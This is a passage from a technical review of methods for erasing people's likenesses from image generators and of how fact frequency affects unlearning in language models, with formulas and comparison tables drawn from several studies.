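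None of these three studies groups the erased people by image count. When the prompt contains the name, recognition of most people in the five-celebrity and four-celebrity tests is close to zero, which leaves almost no variation for frequency to explain. When the prompt omits the name, Lawrence and Trump stand out. Trump has more training pictures than anyone else in Verma and colleagues' list of celebrities, but this does not by itself show that frequency protected his likeness.

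One person is weak evidence for that, and eight of the 11 methods did erase him. His prompts may simply have identified him more clearly than the other people's prompts did, and each prompt produced only five pictures. The AI checks might also count a picture as him because of the hair and red tie, even if the face is wrong. Lawrence's case suggests that a strong association with one role may matter more than the total number of pictures of a person. A few thousand stills with captions that mention Katniss Everdeen could be enough for that name to still produce Lawrence's face after erasure, regardless of how many red-carpet photographs were in the training data. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare many people with known image counts, using indirect prompts that worked equally well before erasure.

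### Harm to people the model should keep

People who share a first name with an erased person are at particular risk. On MACE's lists, 19 of the 100 people to keep share a first name with someone to be erased. For instance, Amy Adams is on the erasure list, while Amy Poehler, Amy Schumer and Amy Winehouse are on the list of people to keep.

The risk arises because later words don't affect a token's vector in CLIP's text encoder. The vector for "Bill" is therefore the same in "a portrait of Bill Clinton" and "a portrait of Bill Murray", and only the vectors for the surname and the tokens after it distinguish the two men. Any edit that changes how the image network responds to "Bill" in the first prompt also changes its response in the second.

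*MACE*'s focus on the later denoising steps limits the damage to kept people. When the researchers removed this feature, recognition of the kept people fell from 84.6 to 61.8 percent, and recognition of the erased people rose from 4.3 to 18.7 percent. The paper's example pictures show that the model can still draw Bill Murray after Bill Clinton has been erased. Li and colleagues show the same for ANT with John Lennon and John Wayne. These examples are encouraging, but the average over all 100 kept people doesn't show how the 19 with a shared first name fared.

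MACE's edit explicitly protects the names on the keep list, and the test then measures how well the model draws those same people. High retained accuracy therefore shows that a developer can protect the people it lists, but most of the public would not be listed. ESD has no such list, which probably explains part of its poor score.

Everyone on the keep list also passed the 99 percent filter, so their likenesses can get somewhat worse before the detector stops recognising them. The same decline can make a less famous person unrecognisable if the model's likeness of them was barely recognisable to begin with. Both features probably make the test underestimate the harm to people it doesn't include.

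Pham and colleagues measured how harm grows with the number of people erased. They scored pictures of 15 other celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Chris Evans, after erasing only Henry Cavill and again after erasing ten people. They used the same scale of 0 to 100, but a higher score here means the model has kept more of the likeness.

| Method | Other celebrities after one erasure | Other celebrities after ten erasures | The ten erased people |
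|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80.0 | 31.7 | 11.8 |
| UCE | 89.0 | 31.4 | 4.5 |
| AP | 84.4 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| AGE | 73.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ACE | 74.2 | 76.7 | 29.5 |

AP and AGE are fine-tuning methods designed to protect the concepts an edit is most likely to damage, and AGE also searches for a suitable anchor. After ten erasures with AGE, images of the people meant to be erased resembled their reference images more than images of the people meant to be kept resembled theirs, although the two groups had different prompts. ACE did little damage to images of the people meant to be kept but left the strongest traces of the erased people.

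For four of the five methods, editing looked acceptable after one request but did severe damage after ten. A company that received thousands of requests could not assume that each edit would do as little harm as the first.

Training on varied phrases can reduce this harm, but not with every method. When Pham and colleagues trained AP this way, the score of the other celebrities after ten erasures rose from 15.0 to 51.2, while the score of the erased people fell from 13.6 to 6.1. The same change lowered UCE's score for the other celebrities from 31.4 to 24.4.

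### Do overlapping concepts make harm unavoidable?

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that better algorithms can't remove all of the harm. After someone erases horses from a model, it may still draw a horse when prompted for a jockey, and it may draw donkeys badly. They attribute both failures to overlap in how the network represents horses and donkeys, which means that an edit that blocks every way of producing a horse also affects donkeys.

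They make this precise with the network's activations, the numbers it computes partway through generating a picture. All the activations that lead to pictures of a concept form that concept's region. The overlap $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\left(R_{\text{target}} \cap R_{\text{others}}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(R_{\text{target}}\right)}$$

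An erasure is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt at all produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. If $\gamma$ is a limit on how far the edit moves the activations for other concepts on average, the theorem states that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Suppose a prompt almost always produces the target in the original model. If robust erasure limits that probability to at most $\varepsilon$, the probability has to fall by at least about $1-\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues assume that changing the activations alters this probability by at most $L$ times the size of the change, so the edit has to move the activations by at least about $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Where the target's region overlaps with others, the edit moves their activations too.

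The experiments fit this pattern. None of the 13 methods combined strong erasure with good preservation of related concepts. After erasure with STEREO, one of the most aggressive methods, the model generated the target for only 3.5 percent of indirect prompts, but STEREO scored 18 for preserving related concepts. The milder SEOT scored 85 for preservation, but the model still generated the target for 24.5 percent of indirect prompts. STEREO's preservation score fell steadily as overlap increased, from 32 for castles (estimated overlap 0.27) to 2 for dogs (0.89).

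However, the theorem is about activations, not pictures. The assumption about $L$ limits how much the output can change when the activations move by a given amount, but it doesn't imply that a large movement must spoil a picture. A model could in principle process donkeys differently after the edit and still draw them well, so the claim that related concepts visibly suffer depends on the experiments. Overlap can't fully explain those results either, since STEREO did badly even on castles.

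Some of the measured overlap is also unavoidable because some related concepts are examples of the erased concept. The concepts related to "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and erasing dogs necessarily erases labradors. For "horse", the word "mare", meaning a female horse, accounts for 0.78 of the total overlap of 0.81.

Wang and colleagues studied object categories, so applying their argument to faces takes an extra step. A person, unlike an object category, has no subtypes. But portraits of two actors have nearly everything in common except the details of the face, so their activations might still overlap heavily.

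The tests on people give this idea mixed support. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, UCE, ESD and Ablating Concepts all did the least damage to other celebrities when the erased person was Elon Musk. The other four erased people were entertainers, like most people on the keep list, so they may have overlapped more with that list. This is weak evidence, though, because Musk was the only businessman erased.

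ANT, however, matched MACE's accuracy on the erased people and raised recognition of the kept people from 84.6 to 88.1 percent. Such improvements suggest that much of the harm to other people still comes from the methods themselves. They don't contradict the theorem, which applies only to erasures that work against every prompt. MACE's erasure doesn't meet that condition, because a prompt using a film role still produced images of Jennifer Lawrence.

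The hardest overlap to avoid may be between a person and their roles. To stop "Katniss Everdeen" from producing Jennifer Lawrence's face, a model has to draw Katniss as somebody else, which damages the character as film audiences know her. If the character is preserved, users can still get Lawrence's face by prompting for Katniss. Developers would have to choose between fully erasing the actress and keeping the character.

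## People with few or no training images

The celebrity tests all use people whose faces the model can already draw. If the model produces a made-up face for someone's name, editing the name cannot remove a likeness, because the model has none. The danger to that person comes from others who have a photograph of them.

### Erasure with nothing to erase

An unknown person passes the name-level test before any edit, so a fairer score would measure the change:

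$$G = s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}$$

where each $s$ is the average face similarity between pictures generated from the name and a real photograph of the person. If a celebrity's similarity falls from 0.50 to 0.10, $G$ is 0.40. If the unknown person's falls from 0.04 to 0.03, $G$ is 0.01, which is probably noise, even though their final score is the lower of the two.

The stricter definition of forgetting, which compares the edited model with one retrained without the person's data, has a similar problem. If the training data contains no pictures of someone, the original model already meets the standard because there is nothing to remove. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about language models, using the example that a model trained on no text about tigers has perfectly unlearned them. But a user can still explain in the prompt that a tiger is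 a big, striped cat, and a model that has learned about cats and stripes can use that description to reason about tigers.

A photograph can play the same role for an image generator. The generator can already draw faces in general, and the photograph specifies which face to draw.

If the training data includes 20 pictures of someone, the model may still contain something to remove, such as a memorised photograph or a weak link between the person's name and face in the text encoder. Removing it wouldn't stop anyone who has a picture of that person from generating new images of them.

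### From a photograph to a new picture

Some generators take a photograph of a person along with the text prompt. In FastComposer, CLIP's image encoder turns the photograph $x$ into a vector $z = \varepsilon(x)$, and a diffusion model $D$ generates a new image $y = D(z, t)$ from that vector and the prompt $t$. A user can upload a colleague's profile picture and ask for an image of the colleague on a beach.

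Arc2Face, a generator built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, works directly from a face embedding, a list of 512 numbers that the face-recognition network ArcFace computes from a photograph. Arc2Face pads the embedding with zeros to the length of a token vector and inserts it into a fixed prompt, roughly "photo of a person", where a name might go. ArcFace learned to tell faces apart in general, so it can produce a usable embedding for someone it has never seen.

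Developers routinely test these systems on unfamiliar people. *AnyPhoto* (2026) uses a benchmark of pictures showing one to four rarely photographed people, none of whom appear in the training data. Keeping test subjects separate from the training data can be hard to guarantee. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), which transfers a person's face onto a picture of somebody else, tested 240 pairs, then repeated the test on the 170 pairs left after removing every target who closely resembled someone in its training data.

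Older methods such as DreamBooth fine-tune the generator on a few pictures of a person. They are slower because they need a new round of training for each person, but they add the likeness to the weights, so the generator can then draw someone it couldn't before. They can also restore a person's likeness after a developer has erased it.

People can try to protect their photographs by adding invisible changes that disrupt these generators. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, object that this works only if every available picture is protected, and that it does nothing about pictures already in circulation or taken in secret. They change the generator instead.

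### Making a photograph produce someone else

Shi and colleagues' method, IREU, edits only the image encoder and needs one photograph of the person. A face-swapping program first puts another person's face into that photograph. The two versions differ mainly in identity, so the difference between their vectors,

$$\Delta z = z - z_{\text{swap}},$$

shows which dimensions respond most to a change of face. IREU selects the 40 percent with the largest differences and sets a new target for the encoder:

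$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,(M \odot \Delta z)$$

Here $M$ is 1 for the selected dimensions and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ is 100. Training moves the encoder's output for the photograph towards $\tilde z$, far from its original position, while a second term keeps its output for other people's photographs unchanged. The choice of swapped face only moderately affects which dimensions are selected. When the researchers tried ten faces for the same target, any two of the masks shared about 70 percent of their dimensions, compared with 40 percent expected by chance.

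For Arc2Face, Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, adapted ESD, the method that trains a model away from a name. ESD steers towards what the model draws with no prompt, but Arc2Face draws a generic face in that case, and steering towards it can change other features or spoil the picture. PIU steers towards a specific anchor person instead:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{anchor}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{person}} - \epsilon_{\text{anchor}})$$

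With $\eta = 0$, the model would only learn to draw the anchor. This setting left recognisable traces of the original person, so the main experiments used $\eta = 1$, which also pushes the prediction away from that person. The anchor's embedding has a similarity of about 0.2 to the target's. Closer anchors weakened the erasure, and more distant ones made the pictures worse.

PIU also mixes the embeddings of several photographs of the target in random proportions, so that the edit covers the region around a face, not just a few points. It changes 4.29 percent of the weights, all in cross-attention layers. Training the whole network reduced the target's similarity further, but it also badly damaged the model's likenesses of everyone else, whose average similarity fell to 0.29.

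Two other methods edit EG3D, a generator that draws a face from a list of numbers called a latent code. It has no text prompt, but a separate network can find the code that reproduces a given photograph. In Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LEGATO*, the replacement for a person's code $w_u$ lies on the far side of the average face $\bar w$:

$$w_t = \bar w - d\,\frac{w_u - \bar w}{\lVert w_u - \bar w \rVert}$$

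Whatever distinguishes the person from the average thus gets reversed, and $d$ sets by how much. LEGATO leaves the original generator untouched and inserts small trainable adapters between its layers. These have 1.51 million parameters, compared with 28.2 million for fine-tuning the generator. Each adapter changes the signal in four small steps,

$$h(t+1) = h(t) + \Delta t\, f(h(t), t, \theta),$$

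where $h$ is the signal, $f$ is the trained function, $\theta$ its parameters and $\Delta t$ the step size.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead train a network to pick a separate replacement face for each person. They then fine-tune the generator, penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for similar faces. Their method, *SUGAR*, is meant for many removal requests, and they report removing up to 200 people.

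### How well the blocks hold

The table gives results for removing one person at a time.

| Method | Photographs of the person | Part changed | Similarity, photographs used in the edit | Similarity, other photographs of the person | Similarity, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IREU | 1 | Image encoder | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| PIU | About 15, a third of them for testing | Some cross-attention layers | – | 0.31 | 0.72 |
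| LEGATO | 1 | Added adapters | 0.00 | 0.18 | – |
| SUGAR | One or a few | Generator | 0.36 | – | 0.57 to 0.71 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. IREU compares generated pictures with real photographs, and PIU compares them with the person's average embedding. LEGATO and SUGAR compare the generator's output before and after the edit. The low scores in LEGATO and SUGAR mean that the output changed, but they don't measure how good the original likeness was.

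For both IREU and LEGATO, the similarity is close to zero for the photograph used in the edit and noticeably higher, at 0.15 and 0.18, for other pictures of the same person. Those values are still low. When *MYSTIQUE* sorts a person's photographs, it links two pictures only if their similarity is at least 0.30, though it uses a different pair of face recognisers.

PIU's 0.31, down from 0.78 before the edit, is harder to interpret. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues also found the most similar other picture for each photograph in their dataset. The similarities clustered around 0.8 when the two pictures showed the same person and around 0.25 when they showed different people, with a gap near 0.4. So after the edit, the model's pictures resemble the erased person roughly as much as that person's closest lookalike in the dataset does.

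Their second measure checks whether the erased person is still the nearest match among everyone in the dataset:

$$\text{SRK} = \frac{A_r}{A_u + 0.01}$$

$A_u$ is the share of pictures from the erased person's photographs that still match that person best, and $A_r$ is the same share for people the model should keep. The unedited model scores 0.99, and PIU scores 88.96. An adapted version of UCE cut the similarity from 0.78 to 0.59 but scores 1.00, so the erased person was still the best match nearly every time. A moderate drop in similarity can therefore leave someone just as identifiable as before.

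The small constant in the denominator makes SRK misleading at the other end of the scale. If the researchers pooled all 50 people before dividing, as their formula suggests, $A_u$ is at most about 1 percent for WID, an earlier method, and about 0.1 percent for PIU. Yet WID's SRK of 49.28 looks far worse than PIU's. The more important difference is in other people's likenesses, whose similarity was 0.72 after PIU and 0.44 after WID.

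Human judgments support the main results. Shi and colleagues showed 54 participants pairs of pictures generated before and after an edit. Participants thought both pictures showed the same person in 7 percent of pairs for IREU and 28 percent for BIA, an earlier method that edits the denoising network. When the edit covered five people, the figures were 12.5 percent for IREU and 59 percent for BIA. In SUGAR's study of 60 participants, between 80 and 100 percent failed to match an erased person to any of the edited pictures.

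Nguyen and colleagues ran that study partly because they know of no similarity score below which people reliably see a different person. With one removal, the erased person's score was 0.36, which they count as successful forgetting. After 50 removals, the people the generator was supposed to keep scored between 0.35 and 0.36 on the two sets of real photographs, so by this measure their faces had changed as much as the first erased person's had.

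SUGAR still does much less damage than GUIDE, the method it builds on. In the human study, participants correctly matched people the model should keep in 86 percent of cases with SUGAR and 1.9 percent with GUIDE. But 50 removal requests is a small number for a public service, and the people most at risk of damage are those who look like someone on the list.

### Forgetting or blocking?

"Unlearning" is an odd name for much of this. A generator designed to draw people from photographs can draw someone it never trained on. Editing it to prevent this therefore moves it further from a model retrained without that person's images.

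LEGATO's experiments provide a partial test. Chen and colleagues erased from EG3D people pictured in FFHQ, its training dataset, and people pictured in CelebA-HQ, a different face dataset. If the edits worked by removing something the generator had learned about a person, there should have been little to remove for the second group. The table gives the similarity between the faces generated before and after the edit.

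| Method | People from the training dataset | People from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SalUn | 0.02 | -0.01 |
| DoCo | 0.02 | -0.03 |
| LEGATO | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All four methods worked about equally well on both groups, which suggests that they don't depend on the model having memorized the person. The evidence is limited because a person in FFHQ may have only one or a few pictures there, and because scores this close to zero leave little room for a difference. Comparing people with no pictures to people with thousands would be more informative.

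The experiment on Arc2Face can't show whether the edit needs anything the model had learned about a person. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues chose people from the model's training data so that a bad likeness after the edit would not simply reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the face. Repeating the test on people outside that data would show whether the edit depends on such learning.

Bogen and colleagues would call these edits suppression, not removal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, notes that suppression can act on a model's input, its internal signals or its output. By analogy, IREU changes how the generator receives a photograph, and LEGATO changes signals inside the generator. PIU and SUGAR alter the generator's weights, but this doesn't make them removal methods, because the weights may never have held anything specific about the person.

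"Blocking" is a better word, and the difference matters in practice because a block adds information to the model. The edited weights must contain something that distinguishes one stranger's face from all others. Someone with a photograph of that stranger might then be able to find out whether the person had asked for protection. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this is easy if every blocked face turns into the same average face, as they say happens with GUIDE. SUGAR's varied replacements are less conspicuous, but a generator that copies most faces well and fails on one would still look suspicious.

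Some blocks are also easy to undo. Deleting LEGATO's adapters restores the original generator, because its weights never changed. IREU's edited encoder also works in PhotoMaker, another generator, without further training. Shi and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for a company that runs several generators. But it also makes the edited encoder easy to replace, a weakness it shares with TEA's edited text encoder.

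A company that keeps the generator on its own servers could instead compare each uploaded photograph with a list of protected faces and refuse any match. This wouldn't change how the model depicts anyone else, but the company would have to store the protected people's face embeddings, and the matching would sometimes fail. Editing the weights has a clearer advantage when the company wants to publish the model, if users can't easily reverse the edit.

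Suppressing someone's likeness could be called forgetting because the person making the request may care only about the images the model generates. Shi and colleagues treat suppression as a way to meet the duty to erase data under European law. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a request to delete training data may have nothing to do with suppressing outputs. A company could report a block as deletion while leaving the person's photographs in its training data and their influence in the model's weights.

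For a famous person, neither kind of edit is enough by itself. IREU doesn't change the text encoder or the diffusion model, so typing a celebrity's name may still produce the face. Erasing the name doesn't stop a generator that accepts photographs from reproducing the face from one.

### What a little-known person has to supply

A developer can erase a celebrity from a model using only a name, but needs at least one photograph to block a stranger's face. Alper and colleagues note that no complete gallery of people's faces exists and that users may not want to upload their own. People who appear least in the training data may therefore have to give the developer more data than a celebrity would.

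One photograph may be enough to make the edit, but a proper test needs others, preferably with different lighting, ages and hairstyles. This is because blocks work best on the picture used to create them. PIU's 50 test subjects had about 15 pictures each, whereas the average in the dataset was about three. A person with only a few usable photographs might have to choose between using them to strengthen the edit and keeping some to test it.

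The tester also needs a way to recognise the person. The GIPHY detector can't do this for a private individual, so the tester has to compare face embeddings. With Arc2Face, the test risks being circular, because ArcFace supplies the generator's input and would also be used to score its output. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues therefore repeated PIU's test with another recogniser, AdaFace, and again got a similarity of 0.31. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), which proposes a defence against photograph-conditioned generators, uses three recognisers as well as human raters.

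If the company replaces the generator with a version that has a different encoder, it will probably have to repeat the edit. To do so, it must either keep the person's photographs or ask for them again.

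## Language models in which the frequency of a fact was varied

None of the erasure studies described so far compares people who appear in different, known numbers of training pictures. The closest comparisons come from language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers can remove a fact from such a model, such as a person's employer or a country's capital, and check whether facts that appeared often in the training text are harder to remove.

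### Ten thousand invented people

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, which let them decide how often each person appeared. Every person had a name, a pronoun, a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program turned these details into six sentences, choosing one of 50 phrasings for each, and into six questions with answers, such as "Which company did Natalie Schneider work for?"

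The researchers divided the people into four groups. Half of the people were in the retain set, for which the model trained on both the biographies and the questions. The other three groups had about 1,670 people each, and for these the model trained only on the biographies. People in the high-count group had ten biographies each, with the same facts in different words, while people in the low-count group had one. The researchers used the last group to measure side effects.

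The four models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. Each went through the data 100 times, so a low-count person came up at least 100 times and a high-count person at least 1,000 times. By the end, the models completed the biographies almost perfectly and correctly answered about 80 percent of the questions they had not trained on. The high-count group was ahead early in training, but the groups finished close together, so a later difference between them can't simply reflect a large gap in accuracy at the end of training.

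### Three ways to make a model forget

All the unlearning methods in the study minimise a sum of two terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[L_{\text{forget}}\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[L_{\text{keep}}\right]$$

The first term, which differs between methods, removes the chosen answers. The second continues ordinary training on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

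*Gradient ascent* reverses normal training. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The method minimises the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. This logarithm has no lower limit, so the method keeps lowering the probability even after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can ruin the model.

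*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, pushes less as the answer disappears. It compares the current probability with that of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \rho^\beta\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $\log \pi_\theta$ is $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. It starts at 1, as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.18 when the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value.

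Krishnan and colleagues used a simplified version, SimNPO, which needs no original model for comparison and works with $m$, the answer's average log-probability per token:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta m + \gamma}\right)$$

The GPT-2 experiments used SimNPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0$. At these settings, its push to lower a text's probability weakens by only about 11 percent when the average probability per token drops from 1 to 0.1. SimNPO therefore behaves much like gradient ascent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two very different methods would be.

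*Refusal training* teaches the model to reply "I don't know":

$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -\log \pi_\theta(\text{"I don't know"} \mid x)$$

It resembles redirecting a celebrity's name to "a person", because it supplies a replacement without directly attacking the original answer.

### Answering and completing

The researchers applied these losses to the questions and answers but not the biographies, one kind of detail at a time. They then tested each model by asking it the questions and by giving it the beginning of a biography to complete. They scored both tests with ROUGE-L, which measures how many of the correct answer's words appear in the output in the right order.

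After the 20-million-parameter model unlearned employers by gradient ascent, its score on the questions fell well below 20 percent for both high-count and low-count people. But when it completed biographies, it still scored about 20 points higher for high-count people. Someone who used only the questions would have concluded that frequency made no difference.

More details about high-count people also survived in the larger models and under SimNPO. Larger models suppressed the answers well but retained more of the biographies, so the gap between answering questions and completing biographies widened with model size. However, even the largest model is very small by current standards.

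Refusal training was the exception because it caused no loss for frequency to affect. The models stopped answering questions, but biography completion never fell below 98 percent for either group. Krishnan and colleagues think this is because "I don't know" never appeared in the original training data, so the models memorised it as a response to the questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that refusal training tends to hide knowledge. After a few steps of further training on similarly worded text, models that had learned to refuse recovered almost everything, while models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered less.

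Unlearning also reduced performance on a separate group of people whom the edit should not have affected, by 25 percent in question answering and 10 percent in biography completion.

The experiment benefits greatly from the researchers setting the frequencies themselves, but it doesn't completely isolate repetition, because the high-count people had ten differently worded biographies and so differed from the low-count people in variety as well as number. Variety can matter by itself. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies into the training text of much larger models. With many copies, a model trained on paraphrases revealed more personal details when given only a name than one trained on exact duplicates.

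### Real facts with counted appearances

Krishnan and colleagues then used OLMo-7B. Its training data is public, so they could count how often the two parts of a fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They used countries and their capitals, books and their authors, and a mixed set of facts called ZSRE. They sorted each set by count into three equal groups, unlearned up to 100 facts from the top or bottom group, and used the middle group to protect the model's other knowledge.

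| Facts | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

"Low" and "high" are relative to each set. A typical low-count capital appears near its country about 40 times as often as a typical low-count book title appears near its author.

The researchers asked the edited model reworded questions. They also showed it each question with the correct answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". When the edits reduced the model's other abilities by similar amounts, scores on both tests generally fell further for low-count facts than for high-count ones. In some cases the model stopped giving a high-count answer, but its score on the true-or-false test for that answer stayed above 99 percent. That test used only correct answers, so a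 model biased towards "True" would do well on it. This bias should raise the scores of both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

Refusal training also showed a frequency effect here, at least for the capitals and the mixed facts. This fits the explanation for the GPT-2 exception, since OLMo had probably already been trained on many instances of "I don't know". The evidence is less clear for books. The paper's text reports the effect for every experiment, but its captions for the books report it on only one of the two tests for gradient ascent and refusal training, and on neither for SimNPO.

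Some of the counts are also too low. The low-count group of books includes "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", whose full title appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times. The training data must link "Othello" with Shakespeare far more often. This kind of undercount, which also affected Thandiwe Newton's pictures, makes the low-count group look harder to erase than it should.

### When fine-tuning supplies the rare facts

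Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, used popularity instead of counts. Their benchmark, UNLamb, contains about 11,600 questions on many topics, ranked by the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. They erased the most or the least popular 5, 10 or 15 percent from Meta's LLaMA-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and from Google's Gemma 7B.

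Before unlearning anything, the researchers fine-tuned each model on all the questions, which greatly affects the comparison. The original 8-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 0.54 on the most popular 15 percent of facts but only 0.05 on the least popular. After fine-tuning, it scored almost 1 on both, so nearly all of its score on the least popular facts came from five recent passes through the benchmark. An equivalent test on an image generator would involve training it on an unfamiliar person's face and then erasing that face.

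The study compared gradient ascent and NPO with two other methods. Gradient difference adds continued training on the retained facts to gradient ascent. RMU changes the model's internal activations:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_\theta - c\,u \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the activation for a token of the answer and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is its value in the original model. The first term pushes the activations for unwanted answers towards a random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, and the second keeps the activations for other answers close to their original values.

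The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the 10 percent sets.

| Method | Gemma 7B, rare facts | Gemma 7B, popular facts | LLaMA-3.1 8B, rare facts | LLaMA-3.1 8B, popular facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| RMU | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

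In Gemma, popular facts were clearly harder to erase than rare ones. Gradient ascent lowered the score for rare facts by almost half, but the score for popular facts by only about 7 percent. However, Gemma had only partly learned the rare facts during fine-tuning, so the test compares partly learned facts with well-learned ones. Gradient ascent on the popular facts also left Gemma's score on the retained facts unchanged at 0.50, so the edit seems to have had little effect on the model overall.

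In LLaMA-3.1 8B, by contrast, gradient ascent and NPO removed popular facts more thoroughly than rare ones, while the other two methods removed them less thoroughly. Gradient ascent also severely damaged the model's other knowledge. The model kept about 41 percent of its other answers after unlearning popular facts and about 87 percent after unlearning rare ones. Scores for other facts about the same subjects were even lower, at 0.32 and 0.84 respectively.

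Most of this damage was probably to knowledge the models had just gained from fine-tuning. Scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell by at most about two percentage points. The smaller models add little to the comparison because fine-tuning didn't teach them the rare facts well. The 3-billion-parameter model scored only 0.21 on them before unlearning.

Small changes in the settings also had large effects. When the researchers erased 15 percent of the facts from the 8B model by gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.00001, the model kept half of its score on the popular facts and nearly all of it on the rare ones. At twice that rate, it lost almost everything, including the facts it was supposed to keep. A comparison at one learning rate can therefore measure one group of facts just before its score collapses and the other just after. All the runs used the same random seed, so it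 is unknown how much the results would vary by chance.

### Facts the model already knew

The same team's next benchmark, DUET, avoids the problem of unknown rare facts by including only facts that LLaMA-3.1 8B could already recall. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) ranks the benchmark's 28,600 facts by the number of Wikipedia links for the subject and the answer combined. A fact can therefore count as popular mainly because its answer has many links, as France does for the question "Which country is Cayenne in?"

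The main experiments cover only cities, with 482 popular facts and 482 rare ones to erase. They test each method on the model as Meta released it and on a copy fine-tuned on the benchmark. After gradient ascent on popular facts, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 0.935 to 0.206, while the released model's score rose from 0.766 to 0.918.

Borisiuk and colleagues' second measure casts doubt on their suggestion that the unlearning acted as extra training on familiar facts for the released model. Another language model rated the accuracy of the same answers at 0.915 before the edit and 0.804 after it. After the edit, the answers therefore shared more words with the reference but were less often correct. The edit may have changed the form of the answers, for example by making the model name several countries, one of them right. The fluency rating also fell, from 0.90 to 0.74. The safest conclusion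 is that the popular facts resisted unlearning more than the rare ones, whose judged accuracy fell about twice as far, from 0.584 to 0.368.

In the fine-tuned model, popular facts were easier to remove than rare ones. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO all left lower scores for the popular facts. This was also true when the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights, instead of a small set of added ones, and used a higher learning rate. In that setting, gradient difference left scores of 0.04 for popular facts and 0.94 for rare ones.

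A smaller test with facts from several domains showed the same reversal. After unlearning, popular facts kept higher scores than rare facts in the released model but lower scores in the fine-tuned model. The reversal did not appear with UNDIAL, which retrains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. With that method, popular facts kept higher scores in both models.

Gemma 7B did not show the strange increase. Gradient ascent cut its score on popular facts from 0.698 to 0.032 in the released version and from 0.994 to zero in the fine-tuned version. Yet UNLamb, by the same team, found that gradient ascent barely affected popular facts in a fine-tuned Gemma 7B. The two tests differed in the facts used, the number of facts and the learning rate, so it is unclear which difference changed the result. Together, they do not support a general conclusion that popular facts resist unlearning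 in Gemma.

### Resistance and damage

Much of the disagreement comes from using "harder to unlearn" for two different outcomes. A fact may survive the edit, or it may disappear and take other knowledge with it. Two ratios separate them:

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{F_{\text{after}}}{F_{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{damage} = 1 - \frac{K_{\text{after}}}{K_{\text{before}}}$$

$F$ is the score on the facts to forget, and $K$ is the score on the facts to keep. The table lists both scores for gradient ascent on each of the two benchmarks.

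| Model | Resistance, rare facts | Resistance, popular facts | Damage after erasing rare facts | Damage after erasing popular facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNLamb, Gemma 7B | 54% | 93% | 20% | 0% |
| UNLamb, LLaMA-3.1 8B | 65% | 19% | 12% | 59% |
| DUET, LLaMA-3.1 8B as released | 69% | 120% | 18% | 1% |
| DUET, LLaMA-3.1 8B fine-tuned | 35% | 22% | 6% | 26% |
| DUET, Gemma 7B as released | 52% | 5% | 67% | 75% |
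| DUET, Gemma 7B fine-tuned | 35% | 0% | 6% | 66% |

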